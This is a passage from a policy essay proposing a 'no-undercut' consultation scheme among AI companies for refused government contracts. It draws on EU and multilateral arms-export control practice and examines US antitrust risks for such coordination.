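How much a consultation achieves depends largely on the length of the wait. A long wait gives the refuser time to gather evidence and make its case, but it also gives the buyer time to find an outside supplier and the refuser a chance to obstruct a competitor. Governments need a few weeks because they ask so many people. British officials consulted the embassy in Ashgabat, the Foreign Office's geographical department and its human rights group about the Turkmen jammers. An AI company that has recently refused a contract already has its reasons on file and could probably answer in a week or ten days.

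A three-week wait for an answer may delay a company very little if it consults when it opens negotiations, rather than when it has a contract ready to sign. OpenAI signed a document with the government about an expanded contract on 6 February 2026 and made its deal on 27 February. If it had sent Anthropic a query on 6 February, the three weeks would have ended on the day of the deal. This assumes that Anthropic had already given provisional notice of the uses it would refuse. If OpenAI had instead sent the query on 26 February, the day of Anthropic's final refusal, it would have had to wait until 19 March for an answer.

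The EU's choice on silence seems right for companies too. If the second seller had to wait for an answer, the refuser could block the sale by never replying. A government might fail to reply because it is overworked, but a company would also have a commercial motive, since the customer might come back during the delay. The current EU guide's open-ended extension creates a milder version of this problem, so an agreement among companies should restore the 2009 limit of one extra week.

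Treating silence as consent can also be a mistake, because a small company that refuses a powerful customer may not have the staff to answer queries from four larger rivals, or may be afraid to put its reasons on paper. The original notice should therefore still count after the deadline, and the second seller should still have to answer the reasons given in it. Article 4 seems to work this way for governments, since it makes no exception for a refuser that didn't reply.

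### Explaining the sale or giving it up

A duty to abstain from a deal that another supplier has refused would be far more effective than a duty to explain taking it. If France had to refuse whatever Germany refused, the police force would get no rifles from either. But the first company to turn a customer down would decide for the whole market, and it might have misjudged the risk. It might also have refused because it wanted a better price, and called that a safety concern. A competition authority would question such a rule.

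A duty to explain leaves the decision with the second seller but makes it harder to decide carelessly. How much harder depends on what the explanation has to contain, because a company could write "We assessed the risk and were satisfied" with no effort. The second seller should respond to each point of the refuser's evidence, saying whether it disagrees with the facts, has dealt with the danger some other way, or accepts the danger.

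OpenAI published a fairly detailed defence of its Pentagon deal the day after signing, so it was evidently willing to explain itself. But Altman had said he didn't know the details of Anthropic's offer. If OpenAI had consulted before signing, it would have had to explain why a weapons clause tied to the department's own policy was good enough, when Anthropic had turned down terms it thought the department could set aside.

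The effect of such an explanation would depend on the seller's motives. In the model of three competing companies, a company with a harm of h = 50 gains 70 by selling alone, and having to write a confidential letter to a rival is unlikely to come close to offsetting that gain. A company that sells because it has underestimated the danger is more likely to change its mind, but mostly because of the refuser's answer. Having to write an explanation mainly ensures that somebody at the company reads that answer carefully.

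Explaining to a competitor why it made a sale could also expose an AI company's confidential information. A French official can tell a German official why France approved the rifles without revealing how a French factory makes them, but an AI company might have to describe its safeguards, its customer's plans and its contract. It could instead send the full explanation to an independent intermediary, which would check that the company had answered every point and pass a summary to the competitor.

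### What to compare when one model serves every use

The EU's test works less well for a general-purpose model, because a ministry that wants to rank dissidents and a town council that wants to summarise planning applications may buy the same product. The test for an AI contract could compare the model, the safeguards, the end-user or the permitted uses.

The table shows the result of each test on three cases. In the first, OpenAI signs with the Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal, which should count as a match. The second should not, because a rival sells the Pentagon a model for drafting letters, under a contract that uses Anthropic's own wording to exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The third clearly should count as a match, because the interior ministry gets its ranking system through a contractor that uses a rival's model.

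| What the test compares | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Letters for the Pentagon | Ministry buys through a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Match only if similar ability is enough | Same false match if similar ability is enough | Match only if similar ability is enough |
| Safeguards | Probably no match | Depends on the safeguards | Hard to tell, because the contractor can add or remove some |
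| End-user | Match | False match | No match if the contractor counts as the end-user |
| Permitted uses | Match on weapons, and at first on surveillance | No match | Match if the contract leaves the ranking open |

**Comparing the model** doesn't reliably identify the same deal. OpenAI doesn't sell Claude, so a test that required the same model would never find a match between competitors. Treating models of similar ability as the same, much as officials treat two countries' rifles, would match too many deals, including the letter-drafting contract, which uses the same kind of model. Ability may still help exclude cases, since a system that can only transcribe speech is no substitute for one that can plan a military operation.

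**Comparing the safeguards** would let the second seller skip the consultation if it was confident it had dealt with the danger, though this is a more tempting test. OpenAI argued that its deal differed from the one Anthropic refused because its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI controlled. Under a safeguards test, that would probably have been enough to avoid consulting Anthropic. In a consultation, Anthropic might have pointed out a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards or been persuaded by them.

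Safeguards can also change after the contract is signed. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, so a comparison of safeguards made at signing could soon be out of date. A company's safeguards are a good reason to go ahead after a consultation, and belong in its explanation.

**Comparing the end-user** would flag every Pentagon deal, including the harmless ones. After Anthropic's refusal, each of the eight companies that the Pentagon later named for its classified networks would have had to consult Anthropic for three years about anything it sold to the Pentagon. Anthropic would have learned a great deal about its competitors' business with one of the world's largest customers, and the companies would soon have stopped taking the queries seriously.

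A narrower test could compare which office or unit will use the model. The EU guide has officials establish which branch of the security forces will receive a weapon, because the army may have a record of repression where the navy has none. That works for weapons physically delivered to a specific unit, but a department that buys access to a model can extend it to another unit without signing anything new.

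**Comparing the permitted uses** shows whether the new contract would let the customer do what the first supplier refused to allow. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on existing law and policy, so it does not rule out everything Anthropic refused. Under this test, OpenAI would have had to consult.

OpenAI's original terms also match the deal Anthropic refused on surveillance, because they didn't clearly cover the purchased records that worried Amodei. The amended terms are much harder to judge, since the main remaining doubt is about incidental profiling. Officials following the EU's 2009 advice would consult because they were unsure whether the terms matched. xAI's contract clearly matches, because it permits "all lawful use" and Anthropic had objected to uses that the law allows.

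### Why permitted uses fail least

The permitted-uses test has two serious weaknesses. A customer can lie about what it wants, and lawyers can write a restriction that sounds like the refuser's but allows more. A clause requiring "appropriate" human judgment, for instance, could allow almost any use.

The companies can reduce the second problem by deciding in advance to consult when it is unclear whether the new contract permits the refused use. They should treat the use as permitted unless the contract excludes it at least as broadly as the refuser wanted to. Under that rule, a vague restriction leads to a consultation, and so does an "any lawful use" clause whenever the refused use is legal. Some customers will want such a clause only because it is simpler for their lawyers, and the consultation will find nothing alarming. An unnecessary consultation takes a week or two, but if the test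 misses a real match, the second seller never hears the refuser's reasons.

The rule doesn't help much with a customer that lies. The interior ministry could sign a contract that bans political surveillance and then carry out that surveillance anyway. But such a lie would also defeat the other tests, except a very broad end-user test, and a company that has the ban in its contract can at least cut the ministry off if it discovers the surveillance.

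The end-user has to match as well as the permitted uses. Otherwise, if a company's standard contract allows facial recognition, every sale it made to a shop or an airport would match a rival's refusal. A workable rule might be that a request matches a refusal if the same organisation, or somebody acting for it, would use the model, and the new contract would allow what the other supplier refused. The rule doesn't depend on which model is requested, so a new release wouldn't by itself cancel the refusal.

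Companies should check the uses before they check the end-user. A contract that excludes the refused use for every customer can't match the refused deal, so a company needs to find out who the customer is only when its contract leaves a listed use open. A company with millions of customers couldn't investigate them all, but checking uses first leaves only a few to investigate.

### Sales through a contractor or a cloud provider

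The Pentagon got Claude on its classified networks through Palantir. Suppose that after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, a rival had sold its model to Palantir for the same system. The rival's customer would be Palantir rather than the Pentagon, so the rival might not recognise the deal as the one Anthropic had refused.

One rule in the EU guide would make this worse. When an exporter sells to a firm that resells the goods on the local market, the Council of the European Union treats that firm as the end-user, presumably because it is practical for goods that go to many small buyers. If Palantir were treated as the end-user in the same way, any refused customer could avoid a match by hiring a contractor.

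A better template is the guide's advice on parts that another country builds into a product for re-export. Officials consider how significant the part is to the finished product, what worrying uses that product might have, how easily somebody could remove the part, and the standing of the firm that receives it. In the ministry's ranking system, the language model reads the messages and produces the ranking, so it is about as significant as a part can be. A contractor with general access to a model can also do something roughly equivalent to removing the part, by using the model in a system for another client without asking the company that made it.

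When a private firm working for the Iraqi government or the multinational force in Iraq wanted military equipment, the UK Government required assurances about the end-user and a certificate from the government or force that employed the firm. AI companies could similarly ask a contractor for a signed statement from the agency that will use the system, listing the agency's intended uses. If the agency won't sign, perhaps because the work is secret, the company should assume that the agency may use the system for anything the contract allows.

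The same deal is harder to recognise when models are sold through cloud providers, because a provider may offer a dozen companies' models to customers the developers never meet. A developer can apply its use restrictions to all these customers through its contract with the provider. If that contract excludes the refused use, a customer's deal doesn't match the refused one. Otherwise, somebody has to check the customer against the list of refusals, and only the provider knows who the customer is.

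EU governments have faced a similar problem with weapons that several of them build together. A country that supplies components can authorise the country that assembles the weapon to assess the export on its behalf. The assembling country has promised to apply the same criteria, so the supplier has some reason to trust the result. A cloud provider that hasn't joined the agreement has made no such promise, so either the large providers would have to join or each developer would have to write the check into its contract with them. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle were among the eight companies that the Pentagon named in May 2026, so an agreement that covered only the companies that train models would leave the customer three large sellers that wouldn't have to consult anyone.

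## How far the arms export rules held sellers back

In 2024, European Union governments consulted one another 35 times about arms sales that one of them had refused. The Council of the European Union publishes that number by government and destination, but not how many of the sales went ahead, so outsiders have to infer whether the consultations stopped anyone from selling.

### Fewer consultations than in 2012

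Governments used to consult far more often. They opened 123 consultations in 2012, according to the Council of the European Union's *Fifteenth Annual Report* (2013), and 35 in 2023, according to its *Twenty-Sixth Annual Report* (2024). The number was the same in 2024.

| | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 123 | 35 | 35 |
| Members that opened or received at least one | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
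| Received by Germany | 65 | 21 | 12 |
| Opened by Belgium | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| Opened by France | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Destinations concerned | 40 | 16 | 17 |
| Sales approved after a consultation | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Brexit explains only part of the fall. Britain opened 10 of the consultations in 2012 and received 13, which leaves 100 among the other members. Events in Russia and Ukraine explain some of the rest. Consultations about sales to Ukraine fell from 17 in 2012 to two in 2024, and those about sales to Russia fell from seven to none. The EU put an arms embargo on Russia in 2014, which left little to consult about, and since 2022 most members have been arming Ukraine.

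Germany received 53 fewer queries in 2024 than in 2012, more than half of the total drop of 88. Another government should query Germany only when it is considering a sale similar to one Germany has refused. Germany may have refused fewer sales, or other governments may have lost interest in the sales it refused. They may also have stopped asking before approving such sales, which would be a serious failure of the rule. The published figures can't rule this out.

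The French figures are also odd. France is one of the EU's largest arms exporters, and it makes its companies get a licence before they start negotiating, so its officials see deals early. Yet it opened no consultations in 2023 or 2024. Perhaps no French application in those two years matched another member's refusal. Other governments sent France five queries in 2024 about sales it had turned down.

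Consultations are rare compared with licences. EU governments issued more than 33,700 arms export licences in 2023, according to *26th Annual Report on Arms Exports (for 2023) launched* (2024), a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. That is about 960 licences for every consultation. This ratio understates how much the rule is used, because many licences cover sales to allies that no member would refuse, and several governments count a licence more than once if it covers several kinds of weapon.

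The figures give a rough upper limit on undercutting. A government has to consult only before approving a sale, not before refusing one. If every government followed this rule, members undercut one another at most about 35 times in 2024. The true number could be close to zero if the refusing governments' reasons were persuasive, or higher than 35 if some governments approved matching sales without consulting.

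### What outsiders can't count

The Council of the European Union's 2013 report explains that the results of consultations go into the same central database as the denials, so governments could presumably count the undercuts fairly quickly. The table available to the public shows 35 consultations but not how many ended in a sale.

Denials are no better as a measure of restraint. The Council itself warns that manufacturers rarely apply for a licence they expect to be refused, so a government with few denials may be strict or lenient. For example, if every manufacturer knows that a government never licenses tear gas for a certain police force, that government will report no denials, just like a government that approves every application to sell tear gas to the same force.

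The same problem appears in real figures on brokering. An arms broker arranges a sale between two other countries and usually needs a licence to do so. In 2023 EU governments refused four brokering licences, three in Bulgaria and one in Czechia. In 2024 they refused none, while Italy alone granted 306. Brokers may have proposed only harmless deals that year or learned which deals not to submit to officials, or officials may have become more lenient.

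An outsider can't tell a strict government from a lenient one without knowing what each approved. The EU's annual reports are fairly detailed, listing licences issued by exporting country, destination and category of weapon, but they don't name the customers. Someone who knows that Germany refused to license armoured vehicles for a country and that another member state licensed some can't tell whether the vehicles went to the unit Germany had refused or to a hospital in the capital.

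The totals are also hard to compare, because the Council of the European Union lets each member compile its statistics in its own way. Six members, including Germany, don't report the value of what they actually exported, so the Council gives no EU total. Slovakia delayed publishing figures for its 2024 exports to Ukraine and Israel, citing national security.

### A rule that members policed by trust

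In 2002, the members of the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group knew even less about one another's sales, because none of these regimes collected reports of approved licences. If one member refused a sale and another approved it, the first could find out only if the second consulted it or if its own intelligence service discovered the approval.

One State Department official told GAO that the regimes didn't need to share approvals, because members were "self-policing" and were trusted to follow the rule. This argument is weak when the rule covers competing exporters, because a government that breaks the rule is unlikely to report itself.

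Between 1998 and 2002, the US State Department sent at least 34 diplomatic notes to 11 regime members other than Russia, asking whether their planned exports were consistent with their commitments. This was probably a more serious check than anything in the regimes' own procedures, but it depended on American intelligence about other countries' plans and on the US government's willingness to annoy its partners. GAO did not report how many of the exports went ahead.

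In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group start reporting the licences they approved. The members discussed the proposal in September, and some worried about revealing proprietary information. When GAO published its report in October, State Department officials could not say whether or when the group would adopt the proposal. The group's 2019 guidelines do not require members to report approved licences, so if the group did adopt the proposal, it did so in confidential procedures.

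Reports of approvals help only if they are detailed. Wassenaar members reported approvals of semiconductor manufacturing equipment, but GAO found that the reports left out what the equipment could do and what the buyer wanted it for. The reports were therefore of little use for judging how advanced the buyer's chip industry was becoming.

An agreement among AI companies could avoid this gap. If companies sent an intermediary both their refusals and the contracts they signed for uses on the shared list, the intermediary could match the two without showing either to a competitor. It could then publish the number of refusals, the number of consultations that followed and how many of those ended in a sale. With only a handful of companies, even an annual total might reveal a customer's identity, so the intermediary might have to wait a year or two before publishing. Companies would find it more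 intrusive to report contracts as well as refusals, but without both, nobody could tell whether the agreement worked.

### Whether governments came to decide alike

The EU's rules also aim to make members' export policies more alike. If they succeeded, consultations should become rarer, because governments that judge a buyer the same way will refuse the same sales. The fall in consultations since 2012 is consistent with this, but also with governments taking the duty to consult less seriously.

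The Council of the European Union reviewed the Common Position in 2012 and judged the text sound, but thought members could do more to bring their policies together. Its report the following year listed the content of denial notifications and the computer system behind them for "significant overhaul". Since 2022 members have also shared an internal database with a page on each destination, so that licensing officers in different capitals can start from the same facts. Because the Council speaks for the governments under review, its admission that their policies still differed is more telling than its praise for its own text, which carries little weight.

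A proper test would compare what EU members sold to the same buyers before and after they adopted their code in 1998. It would also need to include exporters outside the EU, because a war or a fall in the oil price can change everyone's sales at once. Gaps in the export figures make this difficult. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, since members' decisions could become more alike because they all agreed to sell rather than to refuse.

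The export control regimes have a similar aim, and GAO found large differences in how their members applied the same lists. When Wassenaar members changed their list in December 2000, the European Union adopted the changes within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. A buyer could exploit the delay by ordering from whichever country was slowest to update its rules. Some governments could block an unlisted item only by showing that the exporter knew it would help a weapons programme, while others needed to show only that the exporter suspected it.

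Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use exports until June 2000. During those years, Argentine companies needed no licence for these exports, so they could have made sales that other members had refused, and their government would have had no approval to report.

A dispute over fast computers shows how a powerful member can loosen a common standard without undercutting anybody. Wassenaar's list called for a licence to export computers faster than 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The United States formally had the same threshold, but it exempted most sales below a much higher one, even to countries such as China, India and Russia. In January 2002 the President announced that the higher threshold would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Several members accused the United States of acting alone against the purpose of the arrangement. In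 September the members agreed to raise the common threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Commerce Department.

The no-undercut rules could not have caught this, because they apply only after a government denies a licence, and the United States had stopped requiring one. The change may have been sensible, given how quickly computers were improving. But an AI company could do the same by loosening its usage policy. Once it allows a use, it no longer has to refuse contracts for it, and its competitors will soon have to decide whether to keep a restriction that loses them customers. A register of refusals would show only that there were fewer refusals, so companies would also need to report changes to their policies on listed uses.

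### Russian fuel for an Indian power station

The clearest breach GAO described was of a stronger promise than the no-undercut rule. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had promised to supply nuclear fuel and equipment only to countries that accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India had nuclear weapons and did not accept full-scope safeguards, but Russia shipped fuel to its Tarapur nuclear power station in January 2001.

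Russia argued that the group's rules made an exception for safety. It could also point out that inspectors had access to Tarapur, though not to all of India's other facilities. The other members had heard the argument before the fuel left. At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia sent the fuel anyway, and several countries and the European Union protested. In February 2001 the State Department publicly condemned Russia's "disregard" of its commitments.

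Russia almost certainly broke the rule, though nobody had the authority to decide whether the safety exception applied. As far as GAO's account shows, Russia did not undercut a particular denial, so the duty to consult was not at issue. The case still suggests that consultation can do little to stop a sale, because nearly all of Russia's partners objected together in advance, and a single government that has refused a sale could hardly put more pressure on a competitor. The other members could only protest, and Russia evidently thought the sale was worth their protests.

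The State Department said in its comments on GAO's draft that the report had revealed no shortcomings significant for non-proliferation. GAO replied that the regimes' inability to make Russia comply was a major shortcoming. GAO seems to have been right, at least for cases in which a large member has decided to make a sale.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the urging of the United States, exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. In return, India accepted inspection of more of its civilian facilities. But a government that had turned down Indian orders for the previous 16 years had lost business to uphold a requirement that the group then waived.

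### European arms for Saudi Arabia

European governments that had all promised to apply the same criteria split over arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had been bombing Yemen since 2015, and in October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the country's consulate in Istanbul. Germany stopped approving arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and in November it also halted deliveries it had already licensed. Denmark and Finland stopped approving new sales, while Britain and France kept supplying arms.

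In September 2018, before the killing, Spain's government announced that it would cancel a sale of 400 laser-guided bombs because of the war in Yemen. It reversed the decision within about ten days, when a Saudi order for five Spanish warships seemed to be at risk.

The no-undercut rule hardly applied here, because it takes effect when a member refuses a specific sale. Germany had adopted a general freeze, while Britain and France were largely supplying other equipment under contracts and licences already in place. Even if Germany revoked a licence, the other members had to consult only if they then received a matching application.

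EU governments do receive some matching applications. They opened four consultations about sales to Saudi Arabia in 2012, two in 2023 and three in 2024. There is no public evidence that any government skipped a required consultation, so the rule mostly didn't apply, and when it did, a government could obey it and still approve the sale.

Britain's compliance with another rule was more clearly in question. The Common Position requires members to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the weapons for serious violations of the laws of war. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully because it had not tried to assess whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken those laws. The ruling held up new British licences for about a year, until the government carried out a new assessment, concluded that any violations had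 been isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in July 2020. Campaigners brought the case, and the German government played no part in it.

Germany had more influence through its factories than through consultation, because British-built Eurofighters contained German parts and its freeze could hold up British deliveries. This gave Germany something like a veto, which the members had never agreed to give one another, but using it led Britain and France to press for exceptions for joint projects. Germany made such exceptions in March 2019, and in January 2024 it dropped its objection to selling Saudi Arabia more Eurofighters. Maletta (2025), in *ReArm Europe*, sees an opportunity to connect the EU's discussions of transfers between members and of exports to the rest of the world, and the Eurofighter dispute suggests that the two are hard to separate.

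An AI company could have similar influence over a competitor whose product depended on something the company supplied, such as computing power. Some cloud providers are in that position because they host models that compete with their own, but companies that train rival models usually are not.

### Delay, cost and the habit of asking

People who run export controls usually defend them by saying that they slow buyers down and cost them money, and seldom claim that they stop a determined buyer. A State Department official told GAO that the regimes had forced buyers to build elaborate networks for obtaining goods and to settle for older technology. Department officials also said the MTCR had helped end ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. Non-proliferation experts thought that the programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan might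 have been further along without the MTCR. They also credited the Australia Group with raising the cost of chemical weapons, and said some countries had given up trying to acquire them.

A former head of Wassenaar's secretariat said the arrangement had produced "no spectacular results", but he thought the situation would be worse without it.

Many of these witnesses helped run the system they were praising. GAO found that neither the regimes nor the governments it contacted had set criteria for judging success. GAO also declined to give the regimes sole credit, because governments were using other tools against the same programmes. Still, the basic claim is plausible, because if most major suppliers require licences for a missile component, a buyer has to look harder, pay more or accept something worse.

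It is much less clear how much of this the no-undercut rules achieved. The regimes' members also agreed on common lists, shared intelligence about suspicious buyers and sometimes offered rewards. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspection of their nuclear programmes partly in exchange for more cooperation on civilian nuclear power. A critic could fairly credit the lists and the rewards instead. Comparing Wassenaar, which has no duty to consult, with the three regimes that have one would not settle the question, because the regimes cover different goods and Russia belonged to only some of them.

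Delay is also more effective against some buyers than others. A country that needs ten years to develop a missile may lose interest, change its government or run out of money while it looks for parts. A customer that can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier has less to lose by waiting. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, even though rivals were eager to help, but that was because moving the software was difficult, not because of any rule.

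Defenders of the rules also see a benefit in the habit of consulting. Officials who regularly explain their refusals to one another may learn to see risks in the same way, and may think twice before approving a sale they will have to defend to a colleague abroad. In 2013 the Council of the European Union said that notifications and consultations took place "on a daily basis". The habit seems weaker now. Counting both governments in each consultation, the average member took part in about nine in 2012 and fewer than three in 2024.

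The record therefore supports common lists and shared information more strongly than the duty to consult. It contains no estimate of how many sales that duty prevented, and neither GAO nor the Council describes a government dropping a sale because another had explained its refusal. Such cases may well exist but have gone unreported, since a government that changes its mind after a confidential consultation has little reason to reveal that it had been ready to sell.

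## Making an agreement between competing companies lawful

French officials can ask Germany why it refused to license 5,000 rifles without worrying about competition law. But if OpenAI had asked Anthropic why it refused the Pentagon's terms and then refused them too, both companies could have faced a lawsuit accusing them of an illegal agreement.

Competition law applies to businesses. A government that licenses exports uses a public power and sells nothing, and a manufacturer that loses a sale because its government refused a licence has obeyed the law. An AI company, however, decides for itself what to sell, and American competition law is based on the assumption that customers do better when competing sellers make such decisions separately.

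### When an agreement is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A company acting alone can generally refuse any customer. But competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked each for the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each knew the plan involved the others and took part.

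Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that the companies lose whatever their reasons were. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the agreement's effects on competition. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

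According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), a joint pause in AI development could count as a limit on output. An agreement not to undercut is narrower, because the companies keep selling everything else, even to the same customer. But it would cut their combined output for the refused use to zero.

An agreement to refuse a risky contract could also count as a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. Courts have treated some boycotts as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their effects, and have weighed the effects of others.

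### Boycotts that reached the Supreme Court

The Fashion Originators' Guild was an association of dress and textile makers who wanted to stop other firms from copying their designs. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, circulated the names of those that didn't cooperate, and fined members who broke the rules. It argued that copying was wrong and that its methods were a reasonable defence. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild, holding that competitors could not set up an "extra-governmental agency" to punish copying, even if state law forbade the copying.

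A no-undercut rule with notices, monitoring and penalties would look a lot like the Guild's system. But the Guild's members were trying to shut out the rivals who made the copies. AI companies that refused to help a ministry rank its citizens for arrest would not be shutting out a competitor, and that difference matters under later cases.

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. It expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing, and Pacific sued. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se unless Pacific could show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed in order to compete. The ruling helps small AI vendors more than the frontier labs, because if all four companies with Pentagon contracts for frontier models had refused together in February 2026, the department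 would have had very few alternatives.

A year later the Court considered sellers who had jointly refused a term their customers wanted, which is closer to what Anthropic did. Health insurers had asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. A group of Indiana dentists agreed not to, arguing that insurers who relied on X-rays would deny patients proper care. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court didn't apply the per se rule, which it said courts had generally limited to boycotts meant to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. The dentists still lost, because they had agreed not to compete on something customers wanted and the Court didn't accept their concern for patients as a justification.

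Engineers had already made the dentists' argument and lost. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap designs that endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court also held that the society's rights of speech and association didn't protect the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

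AI companies would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers did if they said that competition for a contract would lead someone to sell a dangerous system. They could reply that the danger falls on people who aren't party to the sale, such as the citizens on the ministry's list. Felstead thinks this might make a court more lenient when the risk is catastrophic. But the engineers lost even though the people who drive over a badly designed bridge aren't party to the engineer's contract either.

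*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) involved a government buyer. Private lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor people accused of crimes were paid $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. After lobbying unsuccessfully for at least $35, they agreed at a meeting of their association to stop taking such cases until the District paid more, and the District gave in. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se because it fixed prices. It made no difference that the buyer was a government or that the lawyers may have deserved the money.

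AI companies that refuse surveillance work give up money, so the rule against price-fixing probably wouldn't apply to them. But they would still be withholding supply together until a buyer changed its terms. A government lawyer could point out that if companies can win a clause on surveillance by refusing together, they could win higher fees or limits on liability the same way.

### Protest and lobbying

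The Washington lawyers compared themselves to civil rights protesters. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand desegregation and equal treatment. The merchants sued, and the Mississippi courts awarded them more than $1 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. The Court later rejected the lawyers' comparison because the lawyers stood to gain financially from their boycott.

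People who cancel a chatbot subscription in protest have a good claim to the same protection. AI companies that gave up revenue on principle would have a better claim than the lawyers did, but a court would probably hesitate to extend *Claiborne* to them, because the Mississippi protesters were citizens and customers, not rival sellers agreeing about a sale.

Competitors face much less antitrust risk when they only lobby together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Court allowed railroads to campaign jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and in *Pennington* (1965) it extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore ask Congress together to ban surveillance that uses purchased data. But they could not rely on this protection if they agreed to withhold their models until Congress acted. The lawyers lost on this point too, because their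 boycott had restrained trade before the District passed any law.

The protection is less certain when officials are acting as buyers. A federal appeals court held in *Whitten v. Paddock Pool Builders* (1970) that the protection didn't cover attempts to influence officials' purchasing decisions, although other appeals courts have disagreed. A joint letter about general military AI policy would be safer than one about a pending contract.

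### The advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, recently accused the six largest advertising agencies of imposing common "brand safety" standards on where advertisements could appear. Such standards are close to a shared list of forbidden uses.

The FTC started with Omnicom, which was buying its rival IPG for $13.5 billion. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved in September 2025, bars Omnicom from denying advertising money to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client tells it to. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled similar charges in 2026, in a case that eight states joined, according to PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*. Havas later settled too.

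According to the American Action Forum's summary of the FTC's reasoning in the Omnicom case, an agency that refuses a publisher on its own takes a competitive risk because its rivals may keep buying space there, and a coordinated refusal removes that risk. The FTC objected to the agencies' standards because they removed this risk, and AI companies would want a no-undercut rule for the same reason.

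The agencies settled, so no court ruled on the theory in these cases, and the orders are about political viewpoints. The FTC might well accept a standard that ruled out help with nerve agents, but it could object to one that ruled out lawful government surveillance.

### How risky each design is

| Design | Legal risk in the US | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company publishes its own policy and decides alone | Low | Making the policy conditional on what rivals do |
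| Companies write a shared standard that each is free to ignore | Low to moderate | A duty to adopt it, or penalties for leaving it |
| A neutral body passes on notices of refusals | Moderate | Prices, live negotiations, or advice on what to do |
| The second seller consults the refuser before deciding | Moderate to high | Direct contact, followed by a second refusal |
| Companies promise to abstain from deals that others refused | High, possibly illegal per se | Penalties, or members that make up most of the market |

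Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded in agreement the same day. Within a week, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own. They may have trouble proving an agreement, but their complaint shows why a company should announce what it will refuse without adding "if the others do too".

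A shared standard is legally safer if outsiders can help write it and any company can depart from it. It should describe uses, such as using people's private messages to rank them for arrest, and never name customers. The advertising cases suggest that even a voluntary standard becomes legally risky if the companies coordinate how they apply it.

Consultation is riskier for companies than for governments because a court could infer an agreement from it. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI why it refused a customer, and OpenAI refuses the customer a week later. OpenAI may simply have found the reasons convincing, but a jury could conclude that the two had agreed. Sending the questions and answers through an intermediary would help, as long as the second company records its own reasons and the first company has no say in the decision. If the second company goes ahead with the sale, it would help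 to send its explanation through the intermediary too, since having to justify the sale to a competitor can look like a mild penalty for making it.

Felstead grades designs for a joint pause in much the same way. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, a scheme in which each lab contracts separately with a common auditor raises more, and a formal agreement raises a great deal. He points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but also help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

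This creates a problem for the middle case in the model of three sellers, where h = 50 and the companies need a promise backed by a penalty. That promise is the riskiest design in the table unless each company makes it to the public on its own. At h = 150, assurance is enough, and separate public policies can provide much of it.

### Sharing information without agreeing what to do

Courts generally judge a pure exchange of information under the rule of reason, but according to ProMarket, the Justice Department considers an exchange alone enough for a violation. The risk is greatest when there are few sellers and the information is recent, specific and about prices. A refusal notice can leave out the price, but it would still be recent and specific and would circulate among a handful of companies.

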